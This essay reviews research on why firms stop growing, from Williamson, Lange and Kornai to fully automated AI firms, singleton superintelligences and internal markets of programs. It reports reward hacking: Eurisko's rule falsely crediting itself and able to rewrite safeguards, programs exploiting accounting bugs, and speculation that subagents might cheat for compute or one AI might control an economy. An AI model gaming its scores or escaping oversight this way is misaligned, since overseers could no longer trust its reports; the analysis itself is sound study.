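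Seru's comparison is the best evidence here that ownership itself changes what people do, since both groups of firms had agreed to be bought. It is weaker evidence of why, because Seru's explanation is consistent with two causes. Inventors may have tried less hard because they expected headquarters to take their budgets, or headquarters may have refused to fund their more ambitious ideas. Citations are also an incomplete measure of research, since an inventor who switches to problems that matter only to the new parent company will be cited less by everyone else, even if he works as hard as before.

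Seru also found no difference between the two groups in stock market or accounting performance, and suggests that the buyers made up for the lost research in other ways. They formed more alliances and joint ventures with outside firms, and about 40% of the fall in novelty occurred where the buyer later formed such partnerships. *Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tend to let their divisions control their own research budgets. Both responses in effect take the hardest decisions away from headquarters.

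Koh, Wang and You (2020) confirm that acquired firms become less innovative than firms whose mergers were called off. But they also find that conglomerates as a whole spend less on research than single-business companies and get more innovation from it. The advantage is larger when the divisions use related technologies or when senior executives coordinate their research. Coordination may therefore add more innovation elsewhere in the company than the acquired firms lose.

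### Bureaucracy in 784 manufacturers

Seru studied one cost of ownership. Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, tried to test Williamson's whole account of why large firms become inefficient, using the 784 largest manufacturers in the United States. He took four problems from Williamson:

- employees in a large, specialised organisation feel less committed to it;
- senior managers become cut off and harder to hold to account;
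- employment gives weaker incentives than ownership;
- information gets distorted as it passes through layers of management.

Canbäck found that these problems increased with size and that together they were associated with worse performance. Each of the first three was also associated with worse performance separately, but the result for distorted information was inconclusive. Williamson had stopped relying on distorted information to solve the puzzle.

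Large firms also benefited from economies of scale, so a simple comparison of big and small firms shows no strong connection between size and performance. Consistent with Williamson's theory, firms did better if they were organised into product divisions, each with its own production and sales staff, and if their assets were more specific to one another.

Bureaucracy seems to have slowed large firms' growth more than it cut their profits, as the economist Edith Penrose had argued in 1959. This may help explain why large companies can be sluggish for decades without failing. *Diseconomies of Scale in Large Corporations* (Canbäck, 2004) also noted that no American business had more than a million employees. Walmart, which came closest with 910,000, has since passed two million, so the limit is evidently not fixed.

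The study usefully examines several of Williamson's costs together in many firms, but it is weak evidence of cause. Canbäck had data for a single year, 1998, and every company in the sample had sales above $500 million. A firm that has stopped growing may become bureaucratic because ambitious people leave, so stagnation could cause bureaucracy rather than result from it. Companies that bureaucracy ruined early never became large enough to appear in the sample, which would make bureaucracy look less harmful than it is. Canbäck adjusted for this in only part of his analysis. He had to infer commitment and accountability from organisation charts, annual reports and executives' biographies. He also says that when he calls a hypothesis "confirmed", he means "not rejected".

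### A planning board that copies the market

No conglomerate has come close to owning an economy, but communist states did. Before most of them existed, economists were arguing about whether a single owner could make everyone behave as if there were many owners. Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, claimed in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan rationally. He reasoned that if the state owned all the machines and materials, nobody would trade them, so they would have no prices, and planners could not tell whether a new railway was worth the steel it used.

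The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that the state could supply the prices itself. His plan works like this:

1. People choose their own jobs and buy what they like in the shops.
2. A central planning board announces prices for machines, materials and other things that only factories buy.
3. Each manager accepts these prices and follows two rules. He must use the cheapest combination of inputs, and he must expand production until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for.
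4. The board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up.

The board can balance the supply of steel with demand without knowing any mill's costs. Suppose it sets the price at 100, and the mills produce 8 million tonnes but the factories order 10 million. The board raises the price to 110, the mills expand to 9 million, and the factories cut their orders to the same amount.

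Lange thought his system could do better than capitalism. The board could take account of harm that private firms ignore, and stop managers from exploiting a monopoly. This is very close to Williamson's puzzle, with the state as the owner, about fifty years before his 1985 book. (Lange suggested that grateful socialists should put up a statue of Mises, for having forced them to think about the problem.)

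Mises disagreed, writing in *Human Action* (1949) that such socialists wanted people "to play market as children play war, railroad, or school". He thought Lange had confused running a factory with deciding which factories should exist. In a market, investors make that decision and lose their own money if they are wrong. A manager under Lange's board can imitate their behaviour, but the state bears the loss. The board would also have to choose which managers to trust with capital. Mises had warned earlier that choosing those who promised the highest returns would favour the rash and the over-optimistic.

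Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, attacked Lange's rules in *Socialist Calculation: The Competitive "Solution"* (1940). Lange's managers must produce at the lowest cost, but nobody knows what that is. In a market, somebody who thinks he has found a cheaper method can start a business and undercut the rest. Under Lange's plan he cannot, because the board sets the price. If a manager claims that his costs are as low as possible, the board can check only by working through his decisions again. Hayek added that much equipment is made to order, so no board could list a price for it. Williamson's buyer has the same trouble setting a transfer price for a part that only one supplier makes.

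Lange answered part of this by saying that critics should compare socialist managers with the salaried executives of large corporations, not with owners who run their own firms. Baldenius makes much the same point about mergers. The point is fair, but a corporation's executives still depend on investors who can take their money elsewhere, while Lange's managers depend on a single board. Lange thought bureaucracy was the real danger of socialism, though he saw the same danger in large private companies. He left managers' motives to sociologists, so he never dealt with the part of the problem that later writers on the firm found hardest.

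### Hungary after 1968

No country adopted Lange's plan in full. Hungary came fairly close on 1 January 1968, when its government stopped giving most state firms compulsory output targets. It told them to pursue profit and choose their own suppliers, and it tied managers' bonuses to the results. It freed some prices and continued to fix or limit others. The state still owned the firms, appointed their managers and made the final decisions on large investments.

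In *The Hungarian Reform Process* (1986), the Hungarian economist János Kornai wrote that after the reforms, managers had to please both their customers and the ministries, and the ministries mattered more. Instead of output targets, managers now bargained over taxes, subsidies, loans and official prices. Kornai and Ágnes Matits compared the profits that state firms earned with what was left after these adjustments, and found little connection between the two. For example, if one firm earns 100 and another loses 40, but the ministry's adjustments leave them with 20 and 10, neither manager has much reason to work for profit.

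Kornai had already named this condition the soft budget constraint in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). A firm has one if it expects to be rescued whenever it makes losses, which weakens its reason to avoid them. The rescue may be a subsidy, a tax exemption, a loan that the bank does not expect back, or permission to charge more. Such a firm still prefers profits to losses, but it does not need profits to survive. Its managers spend their time with officials rather than customers. They also order more materials and machines than they can justify, because someone else will pay if the expansion fails, and when all firms do this, shortages follow.

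The officials, like the committee at Oticon, found it hard not to intervene. From 1972 the government placed about fifty of the largest firms under special supervision. Officials usually meant well when they intervened. A town might depend on one factory, or a firm might have lost money only because an official price was too low. Official prices often did cause losses. Because officials set some of the prices, they could not easily tell a badly run firm from an unlucky one, and a strict rule against intervening would have punished both.

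Hungary is informative because the government stopped commanding output but still owned the firms. Firms continued to look to the government, which suggests that an owner's commands were only part of the problem. The evidence is much less clear about whether any single owner would have had the same experience. Hungary had one political party and a commitment to full employment, and many state firms faced little competition at home or from imports. Each of these conditions, separately from ownership, would have made it hard to let a firm fail. The reform also had some success, since Hungarian shops were better supplied than those of most other communist countries, though private plots and small businesses deserve some of the credit.

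### Why a sensible lender pays twice

Kornai attributed much of the softness of budget constraints to paternalism, the state's habit of looking after its firms. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin modeled a lender that cares only about money and found that it still cannot refuse a rescue.

A bad project might cost 1 to start, then turn out to need 1 more before it returns 1.5. Once the lender has made the first payment, it should make the second, because that payment of 1 brings in 1.5 and cuts the total loss from 1 to 0.5. The lender should have refused the project at the start, but at that point it could not tell it from a good one.

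The manager of a bad project knows in advance that it will need refinancing. He enjoys finishing what he starts and suffers if the lender shuts him down, so he applies only to lenders he expects to rescue him. Suppose ten managers have good projects, each of which costs 1 and returns 1.4. A lender that never refinances earns a total of 4 from them. If eight managers with bad projects also apply because they expect a rescue, the lender loses 4 on those projects and makes no profit overall. With a ninth bad project, the lender would do better to stop lending, and the good projects would go unfunded too.

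Announcing a strict policy doesn't help, since everyone can see that the lender will want to break it. Dewatripont and Maskin's answer is to have many small lenders, each with only enough money for the first payment. To rescue a bad project, such a lender has to bring in a second one. The project does well only if the first lender supervises it closely, but most of the return must now go to the second lender, so the first supervises less. If the return then drops from 1.5 to 0.9, no second lender will put in 1. The manager foresees this and doesn't seek a loan. The small lender can carry out its threat because it has so little money, much as Crémer's distant customer can carry out hers because she knows so little.

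The model isolates one cause of rescues from the others present in Hungary's history. It doesn't rely on politics or sympathy, and the lender makes no mistakes after the start. It assumes that managers would rather run a bad project than none, and that the lender cannot recognise bad projects when managers first ask for money. A conglomerate's headquarters is quite similar to the rich lender, since its power to move 100 to the best division also lets it rescue the worst.

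Small lenders make a different mistake by turning down some projects that are good but slow. Suppose a project costs 1, then needs 1 more, and returns 2.5 if its lender supervises it properly, for a net gain of 0.5. If two small lenders had to share it, and weaker supervision cut the return to 1.9, they would lose 0.1 between them, so they would not start it. A rich lender would fund it, but would also keep funding the bad projects that look just like it.

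## Two views of competition inside a single superintelligence

Most of the drawbacks of ownership described so far come from what people want or what they cannot do. The supplier dislikes working in the evenings, researchers fear for their budgets, and no chief executive can learn everything her divisions know. An AI system might have none of these motives or limits. Some writers conclude that an organisation made entirely of AI could grow far larger than any human firm, perhaps until one system ran everything. Others think that intelligence depends on many separate minds arguing and competing, which would be lost if a single mind ran everything.

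### A firm made of copies

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a company in which AI does every job. Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. An AI version of Pichai could run as many copies of itself as the company had chips for. The copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, plan every product and check every change to the software. Nearly every answer to Williamson's puzzle depends on the principal–agent problem, the conflict between a boss and an employee with aims of his own, and Patel says a fully automated firm would not have this problem.

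The copies would also share what they learned. In Patel's account, a central "mega-Sundar" keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing their experience, through summaries or through direct changes to its weights, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned. Copies of one AI could simply pass on the file, so nothing would get distorted on the way, as the owl did in Bartlett's experiment. (Patel suspects that they might still do better to send each other short messages, because having to compress a thought can improve it.)

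A firm made of software could also copy its best team a thousand times. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that they consist of people, who cannot be copied. Patel then asks why an AI firm would ever pay another firm's markup when it could create its own supplier. Citing Coase, he expects AI firms to be much larger than today's firms because organising work inside them would cost so little.

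But he does not think one firm must end up owning the economy. Following Gwern, he argues that planning inside a firm can beat a market in the short run but needs a slower outside test, which profits and losses provide. He also expects the principal–agent problem between the firm and its shareholders to get worse, since the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing. He is only 25% sure that his account is roughly right.

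AI may also make markets cheaper to use. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to create new problems such as congestion. AI could therefore make firms larger or smaller, like the telephone in Coase's account.

### Which limits on firms are human

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, return to Coase's question of why one big firm does not produce everything. They write that the obstacles to this "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People share knowledge slowly and cannot put all of it into words, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, but designers could in principle give an AI agent goals that leave it no reason to shirk, so nobody would need to monitor it.

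In the worked example, suppose the supplier's manager is an AI that does not mind the effort and saves the 50 by using computing time worth 5. The owner gains 45 without promising the AI a bonus, so it does not have to trust her to pay one. Coordination adds 10, for a total of 55, while two separate firms with the same AI managers would earn 45. The merger is therefore profitable, and so is the next one, so Williamson's argument would hold.

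Hadfield and Koh give other reasons AI firms might grow. An AI agent produces data as it works, which the firm can use to improve every copy. Skills learned in one industry may also carry over to another. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which the cost of keeping many different capabilities in one firm gradually falls, until the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. In a longer draft of the chapter, Hadfield and Koh caution that a large firm need not have power over prices, and that such power need not harm consumers.

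Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, had earlier reached a bolder conclusion in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Dai starts from the claim that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. For example, ten people form 45 pairs who might mistrust one another, and a hundred people form 4,950. If every worker were an AI that shared the chief executive's aims, a company would keep the advantages of size while avoiding almost all the costs that arise because people want different things, such as audits and bargaining over hidden information. One company could also supply its own divisions at cost, whereas two separate monopolies would each add a markup.

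Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI should not control everything. Dai thinks some governments may realize this, put their whole economies under one AI and outcompete countries that refuse.

Dai's argument assumes that the copies share their owner's aims. Hadfield and Koh are much less sure that designers can arrange this. A designer cannot specify everything she wants from an AI, just as no contract can cover everything that might happen, so she cannot be certain what the AI is pursuing. AI agents may also find ways to cheat that people cannot detect. Even an AI that isn't lazy could neglect whatever its goal leaves out, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's manager neglects his machine.

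When a thousand people make separate judgements, many of their errors cancel out, but even well-meaning copies may all err in the same direction. Hadfield and Koh mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when about $1 trillion of value disappeared in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse. They also report that independent pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, both in experiments and in real markets. One explanation is that the programs stop exploring alternatives too soon. Rival subagents in an internal market might do the same.

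### What headquarters can know

Hayek's best-known objection to central planning, which he made in a 1945 essay, was that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and nobody can gather it in one place. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use the theory of ownership that Grossman and Hart began to ask whether AI changes this.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. As in Grossman and Hart's model, all three invest effort first and bargain over the proceeds afterwards. Two numbers matter:

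- λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth to her and headquarters when headquarters controls both cafés instead of only hers.
- α is the share of that extra effort's value that she could still obtain by running her own café without headquarters.

Part of a manager's reward for effort is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns them, and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore sure to be better when λ/6 is the larger of the two, which means

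λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get half the value alone, joint control has to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.5 to meet this condition. If she could get only a tenth, multiplying it by 1.3 is enough.

Hayek's objection applies when a manager knows things she cannot pass on, such as what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Headquarters cannot use her ovens well without that knowledge, so the managers should own the cafés. But AI can extract much of this knowledge from sales records and recordings of skilled people at work. Once headquarters has it, the formula applies again.

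Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If there are N cafés and it can handle only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.1, a headquarters that can handle ten of them needs a λ above 11. If it can handle all 100, a λ of just over 1.1 is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, so they predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers.

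They find an early example at Mrs. Fields Cookies in the 1980s. A computer system at headquarters told each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said that the shop manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Cookie shops are much easier to plan than an economy, but the example shows that a firm's headquarters can take over local decisions once it has the data.

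Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, unlike Dai, do not assume that the managers share their owner's aims. In their model, managers may try less hard when they lose their cafés, so ownership by headquarters works better only if improved coordination makes up for the lost effort.

### A market inside one mind

A mind that knew everything its parts knew might still want them to compete, because competition can reveal which of several plans is best. Participants in an online discussion considered how the subagents of a superintelligence could act together if they could exchange only limited information. One proposed that the subagents run prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell claims that pay out if a particular event happens.

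Suppose a claim that pays 1 if a plan succeeds trades at 0.60. A subagent that thinks the plan has an 80% chance of success expects to gain 0.20 by buying the claim, and its purchases push the price up. The whole system can then use the price as an estimate that combines what its parts know, without collecting their reasons.

Subagents could also profit by removing contradictions. If a claim on the plan's success and a claim on its failure both trade at 0.60, a subagent can sell the pair for 1.20 and pay out only 1. It will keep selling until the two prices add up to 1. The proposal covers choices as well as forecasts, so subagents could bet on which action would turn out best. Another participant compared the proposal to theories in which the parts of the human brain that predict best gain the most influence, though the brain does not run an actual market. Researchers have also built AI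 systems whose parts trade with one another.

Patel raises the related possibility that his automated firm could run an evolutionary contest between departments instead of leaving every decision to a board. Departments that performed well would get more capital and computing power.

Together these ideas suggest that one agent could keep the gains of rivalry and avoid its waste. Suppose two competing drug companies each test 100 compounds, 60 of which are the same, because neither tells the other about its failures. A single agent with two rival research teams could have them share their failures and run 140 tests instead of 200. Its parts would not need to advertise to each other or keep standby equipment in case one held up another. The agent could intervene selectively, only when the teams were about to waste effort. None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but it follows from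 their assumptions.

### Why intelligence might stay plural

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the usual picture of a superintelligence as one enormous mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, not from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions handle problems that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this pattern, with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents forming something more like a city than a single mind.

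They also cite evidence from inside individual AI models. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. In a study of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers found that these chains often read like a debate among people with different views who question and correct one another. The researchers prompted and amplified this style of reasoning, and concluded that it partly explained why the models did well on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made models reason more in this way.

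All the voices in such a debate come from one model, so the finding could equally encourage someone who wants to put a market inside a single mind. Evans and colleagues accept that good reasoning can be social even within one mind. They imagine an agent that splits into copies when it meets a hard problem, lets them disagree, and recombines the results, and they see the conflict between copies as a resource.

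Their stronger objection is to a mind that is accountable to nobody. They write that "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself", so a superintelligence that employed its own inspectors would not satisfy them. They want AI systems with different values to check one another, as the branches of the American government do. For example, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for unfair treatment.

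An older forum argument concerns the idea of a singleton, one agent that controls everything. Its author thought that people who expect a singleton are picturing a machine, with every part working toward one goal under central control. Large living systems such as ecosystems and economies seem to work best with many competing agents, some randomness and nobody in charge. The author doubted that perfectly rational agents would agree about everything, because they could not all have the same information. A search also tends to go better from many random starting points. A climber in fog who always walks uphill stops at the top of the nearest hill, but a hundred climbers starting in different places are more likely to find the highest one. The author admitted that competition brings moral problems, but doubted that anyone could get its benefits without it.

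Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer more practical reasons why decisions might stay dispersed even if AI made all of them. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a vehicle there has to make its own decisions. Even machines cannot list everything that might happen, so distant agents may need the right to decide whatever their instructions leave open. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. They also cite two 2025 studies in which teams of AI agents often did no better than a single strong agent, though AI models have changed a lot since then.

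As with Williamson's puzzle, nobody seems to have applied Hayek's objection directly to a single superintelligence. The nearest attempt, *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), uses Coase. It treats an AI system as a set of modules that compete for resources. It argues against making every parameter its own module, because competition uses computing power to measure each module's performance and keep adjusting what it receives. With too many modules, this work would crowd out everything else, but with too few the system would lose the information that competition provides. The proposed design has five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation.

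### Three questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about whether the subagents would have interests of their own. Patel and Dai expect copies to want what the original wants, in which case they need no reward and have nothing to fear from an owner who interferes. But a prediction market works only if its traders try to make a profit. A subagent that gets more computing time by winning bets might come to value computing time for its own sake, and lobby or cheat to get it.

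Even if the subagents care about their winnings, the whole system may not be able to bind itself to pay them and leave them alone. It could see everything they did and overrule them at any moment, as Oticon's committee could, and it would often have a sensible reason to. Evans and colleagues would rely on a separate power to restrain it. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents may be able to read one another's source code, which could let them make promises that people cannot.

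Rivalry inside one mind may also fail to test ideas. Patel thinks even a very capable planner needs a test from outside, and copies with the same training may share blind spots. If every subagent wrongly believes a plan has a 90% chance of success, the claim on it will trade at about 0.90, and none will see a profit in betting against it.

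## Whether the subagents have interests of their own

The supplier in the worked example stays home in the evenings after the merger because he dislikes the work and no longer keeps the savings it produces. Lower rewards can reduce effort only if the worker responds to rewards. An AI system's designers have some choice about whether its subagents respond to them.

### Two ways to build a subagent

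In one design, every subagent has the same goal as the whole system. The AI manager that used computing time worth 5 to save 50 is an example, and it needed no bonus. Because it does not matter whose account shows the gain, the system can reset a transfer price or cancel a project without giving the subagent a reason to work less next time.

In the other design, each subagent has its own score, and the system copies the high scorers and deletes the low ones. A subagent finishes 45 ahead if the system credits it with the same 50, but 2 behind if the system moves 47 of the 50 to another subagent's account. After enough rounds of copying and deleting, the surviving subagents will be ones that do not make such savings.

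An internal market seems to need a separate score for each trader, since traders have to seek a profit. Subagents with a shared goal could still give honest estimates when asked, but the system would need another way to decide how much to trust each one.

The best arrangement would give each subagent its own score that rises only when the subagent helps the whole system. Some researchers have tried to build this.

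### An economy of programs

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe an internal market that learned to solve difficult puzzles. It consists of many small programs, each with some money. Only one program at a time owns the puzzle and may move its pieces. The programs buy the puzzle from one another in a series of auctions:

1. Each program tries its moves on a simulated copy of the puzzle and calculates what the resulting position is worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
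2. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the previous owner. The first winner has no previous owner to pay, so its money leaves the economy.
3. The winner makes its moves on the real puzzle and collects any reward for solving it.
4. If the puzzle is still unsolved, the programs hold another auction, and the owner receives the new winner's bid.

A program that accumulates a lot of money creates altered copies of itself, gives each some starting money and takes about a tenth of each copy's profits. The system charges a small tax on computing time and deletes any program whose money falls below its starting sum.

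The first programs are random code, and nobody designs them to make money. But a program that keeps losing money disappears, so the survivors behave as if they were pursuing profit. Interests of this kind can arise in a system whose parts have no desires.

Baum and Durdanovic give the bids for one game of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides toy cars around a small grid until a marked car can leave. The reward for solving it was 13.

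| Winning program | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.75 | 7.37 from B | 0.62 |
| B | 7.37 | 9.21 from C | 1.84 |
| C | 9.21 | 13.74 from D | 4.53 |
| D | 13.74 | 13 for solving the puzzle | −0.74 |

D also won a fifth auction, in which it paid its bid to itself. Before tax and payments to parents, the four programs together gained 6.25, which is the reward of 13 minus the 6.75 that A paid at the start. Trades between programs only move money around, so the group can gain only by solving puzzles. A, B and C each made a profit by leaving the puzzle in a position that the next program would pay more for. D bid slightly too much and lost money here, though it made profits on other puzzles.

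These rules also discourage the neglect of machines that Williamson expected in merged firms. A program that gained 10 by doing 25 worth of damage to the puzzle would lose overall, because the next bidder would see the damage and offer about 25 less. The program looks after the puzzle because it owns it until the sale, whereas Williamson's manager had already sold his machines when he damaged them.

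### How well the economy worked

The economy did best on Blocks World, in which the player must copy a tower of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time among three stacks. The player earns nothing until the copy is complete. In the best run, the economy solved almost 90% of the problems with towers of 200 blocks, with hundreds of programs acting in turn on each problem. Rival learning methods solved problems with towers of at most 8 blocks.

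Both figures depend on a function, written by hand by the researchers, that counts how many blocks are already correct. Without it, the economy could build towers of about 50 blocks, and the best rival could build towers of 4. The rival also had an easier task, because the researchers gave it a signal when the tower was finished, while the economy had to learn when to stop. This makes the economy's lead more impressive, although Baum and Durdanovic ran the rival methods themselves and may have put more work into their own. Planning programs had already solved a simpler stacking problem with 100 blocks, but their programmers supplied the goal, while the economy had to learn it from its rewards.

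The programs also came to specialise, though nobody assigned them jobs. A few removed wrong blocks from the tower, about a thousand tried different ways of adding blocks, and some declared the tower finished. The program whose moves would add the most correct blocks usually bid highest in each auction and so got the next turn.

The economy learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. In some runs it completed one layer and two pieces of the next. It then stopped improving, because the next step needed a longer piece of code than random changes were likely to produce. In Rush Hour, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles sold with the game across all runs, but never more than nine in one run. Another method that bred programs without a market solved none of the 40 in full.

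Puzzles suit this kind of market because a computer can check conclusively whether each one is solved. The price of every unfinished position ultimately depends on that check. Few divisions of a firm have such a reliable measure of success.

### Loose rules and false credit

Baum and Durdanovic credit the economy's success to two principles. Every part of the puzzle must have an owner who sells only by choice, and trades between programs must neither create nor destroy money. The economy stopped working when Baum and Durdanovic broke either principle.

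In some runs, new programs arrived with money from outside, or a bug let programs create money. The economy immediately learned to exploit the new source, and the programs stopped cooperating to solve puzzles. For example, if a bug paid 1 for every auction won, two programs could keep earning money by moving the same block back and forth without ever finishing a tower.

Taking too much money out was just as harmful. The tax on computing time was about a millionth of a unit per instruction. When the researchers raised it too far, useful programs could not survive and the economy was left with essentially random ones. The effect is similar to that of an owner who takes most of her manager's receipts, though the researchers were not trying to model one. The collapse did not require the programs to foresee or resent the tax.

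In another test, the researchers replaced the ordinary auction with a lottery in which a higher bid only improved a program's chances. In the ordinary auction, a program that owns the puzzle and values it at 10 can keep it by bidding 10, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. In the lottery, a rival bidding 5 would take the puzzle one time in three and pay only 5. Under this rule, the economy never solved a Blocks World problem with more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on the Rubik's cube.

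The lottery is the closest these experiments come to an owner who overrides her managers. It suggests that an internal market can be quite fragile if a program cannot rely on keeping what it has bought. But the lottery overrode the auction at random and very often. An intelligent owner would choose better times to intervene, and the experiment does not show how much harm a few sensible overrides would do.

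In a merged firm, the owner can manipulate the accounts to take a manager's receipts. In Baum and Durdanovic's economy, the programs exploited mistakes in the accounts. In both cases the accounts no longer measure what each manager or program has contributed, so effort shifts towards whatever is still rewarded, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two tasks.

An older program, Eurisko, produced a rule that took credit for discoveries it had not made. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko in the early 1980s. It used rules of thumb to search for new ideas, wrote new rules, and rated each rule for usefulness. One of the rules it had written soon reached nearly the highest possible rating, 999. Lenat examined the rule and eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a promising discovery, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers without removing the others.

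Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the rules could change Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rules could not alter it. Baum and Durdanovic mention Eurisko as a system that did not enforce property rights. A superintelligence with separately scored subagents would need similar protection for its accounts, and its subagents would be far better at finding a way around it.

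### Newer designs for a market inside an AI

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose returning to internal markets, which most researchers abandoned as neural networks improved. They call an economy like Baum's a "deep market" because the programs pass a single good, the whole state of the world, from one to the next. They propose a "wide market" in which programs trade many separate goods at once.

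In a wide market, a program needs only the value of the things it uses and makes. If a program turns one unit of ore into two units of steel, and steel sells for 3 a unit, it can offer up to 6 for the ore without any information about the rest of the economy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect this to allow simpler, more specialised programs, many of which could work at once.

They also suggest charging a small rent to whoever owns the state of the world, because an owner in Baum's economy can block everyone else at no cost by refusing to sell. Such blocking resembles hold-up in a market between firms, so moving the market inside a machine has not removed the problem.

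The paper shows that a market can perform the same calculation as a simple neural network, though it would learn differently. It also claims that a market could spend more steps on harder problems, and that almost any part of the system could improve, because a new trader could profit by making a useful change if the incentives were right. Those incentives are hard to get right. The trader that profited from a bug in Baum's economy was also responding to incentives, and so was the rule in Eurisko.

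Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no experiments and say the field most urgently needs precise theoretical results. They cite one encouraging result from 2020, by Michael Chang and colleagues, about a market where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Chang's group proved that if the market reaches a point where no program could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the system as a whole makes the best possible decisions. So subagents pursuing their own scores can, in principle, serve the whole perfectly, though the proof does not guarantee that a real market will reach that point.

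The practical obstacles are considerable. Trying out programs one after another is less efficient than the usual way of training a neural network, which calculates how to adjust each of the network's numbers. The system also has to keep many unsuccessful programs in memory. In a market with many goods, it has to find prices that balance supply and demand for all of them at once, and that calculation is often too large to carry out.

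Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh think a market of language models would be easier to build. Each model could bid for the right to add the next step to a chain of reasoning, and people would judge the final answer. This would give up one of the puzzles' main advantages, because a person judging an answer is easier to fool than a program checking a Rubik's cube.

### Four copies in a game

Bidders in such a market might all be copies of one model. *What fully automated firms will look like* assumes that copies working for the same firm would have no conflicts of interest. Researchers have tested a similar assumption by having copies of a language model play games in which each player can gain at the group's expense.

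In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four copies of the same model play a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, every copy received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each point contributed raised the group's total by 0.6 but left the contributor 0.6 points worse off, because it got back only 0.4. Each copy would end a round with 16 points if all four contributed everything, and with 10 if none contributed.

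The researchers told some copies to put the group first, told others to maximise their own points, and gave the rest only the rules. In half the games they told the copies that the other players were the same model, and in the other half they said only that the other players were AI agents. They ran 50 games for each combination. The table shows how contributions changed when the copies were told they were playing against themselves.

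| Model | Told to put the group first | Given only the rules | Told to maximise its own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to nearly 2.5 points more | More in the first half | No clear change |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Up to 1.5 points more | No clear change | Less in later rounds |
| Qwen3 | More in the first five rounds | No clear change | Up to 2.5 points more |
| GPT-4o | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

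Copies that cared only about the group's total would have given all 10 points in every round. But the copies of Llama 4 that received only the rules gave almost nothing by the end, even when they knew who the other players were. If they had all cooperated, each would have earned about 6 more points a round.

Long and Teplica also ran two-player games in which they falsely told a model that its opponent was the same model. In one version, this generally made models with group-minded instructions give less and those with selfish instructions give more, by as much as 4 points. Llama 4 was an exception. The differences mostly shrank when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round. Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes remarked on the repetition, once noting that it had just received the seventh reminder, so the reminders themselves may have made models suspicious.

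This evidence is modest because the models date from 2025 or earlier, the points were worth nothing outside the game, and Long and Teplica say their results do not generalise to real risks. But the game shows that a model can recognise its copies as players and still fail to treat their points as its own.

### Hundreds of strategies from the same model

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used newer models and much larger groups. They asked each model to write strategies for three games and then turn each strategy into code. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies from instructions that used a word such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and 512 from instructions that used a word such as "selfish" or "opportunistic".

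One game again involved contributing to a common fund. The researchers ran each strategy against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents over seven rounds and counted how often the strategy contributed.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Group-minded instructions | Selfish instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |

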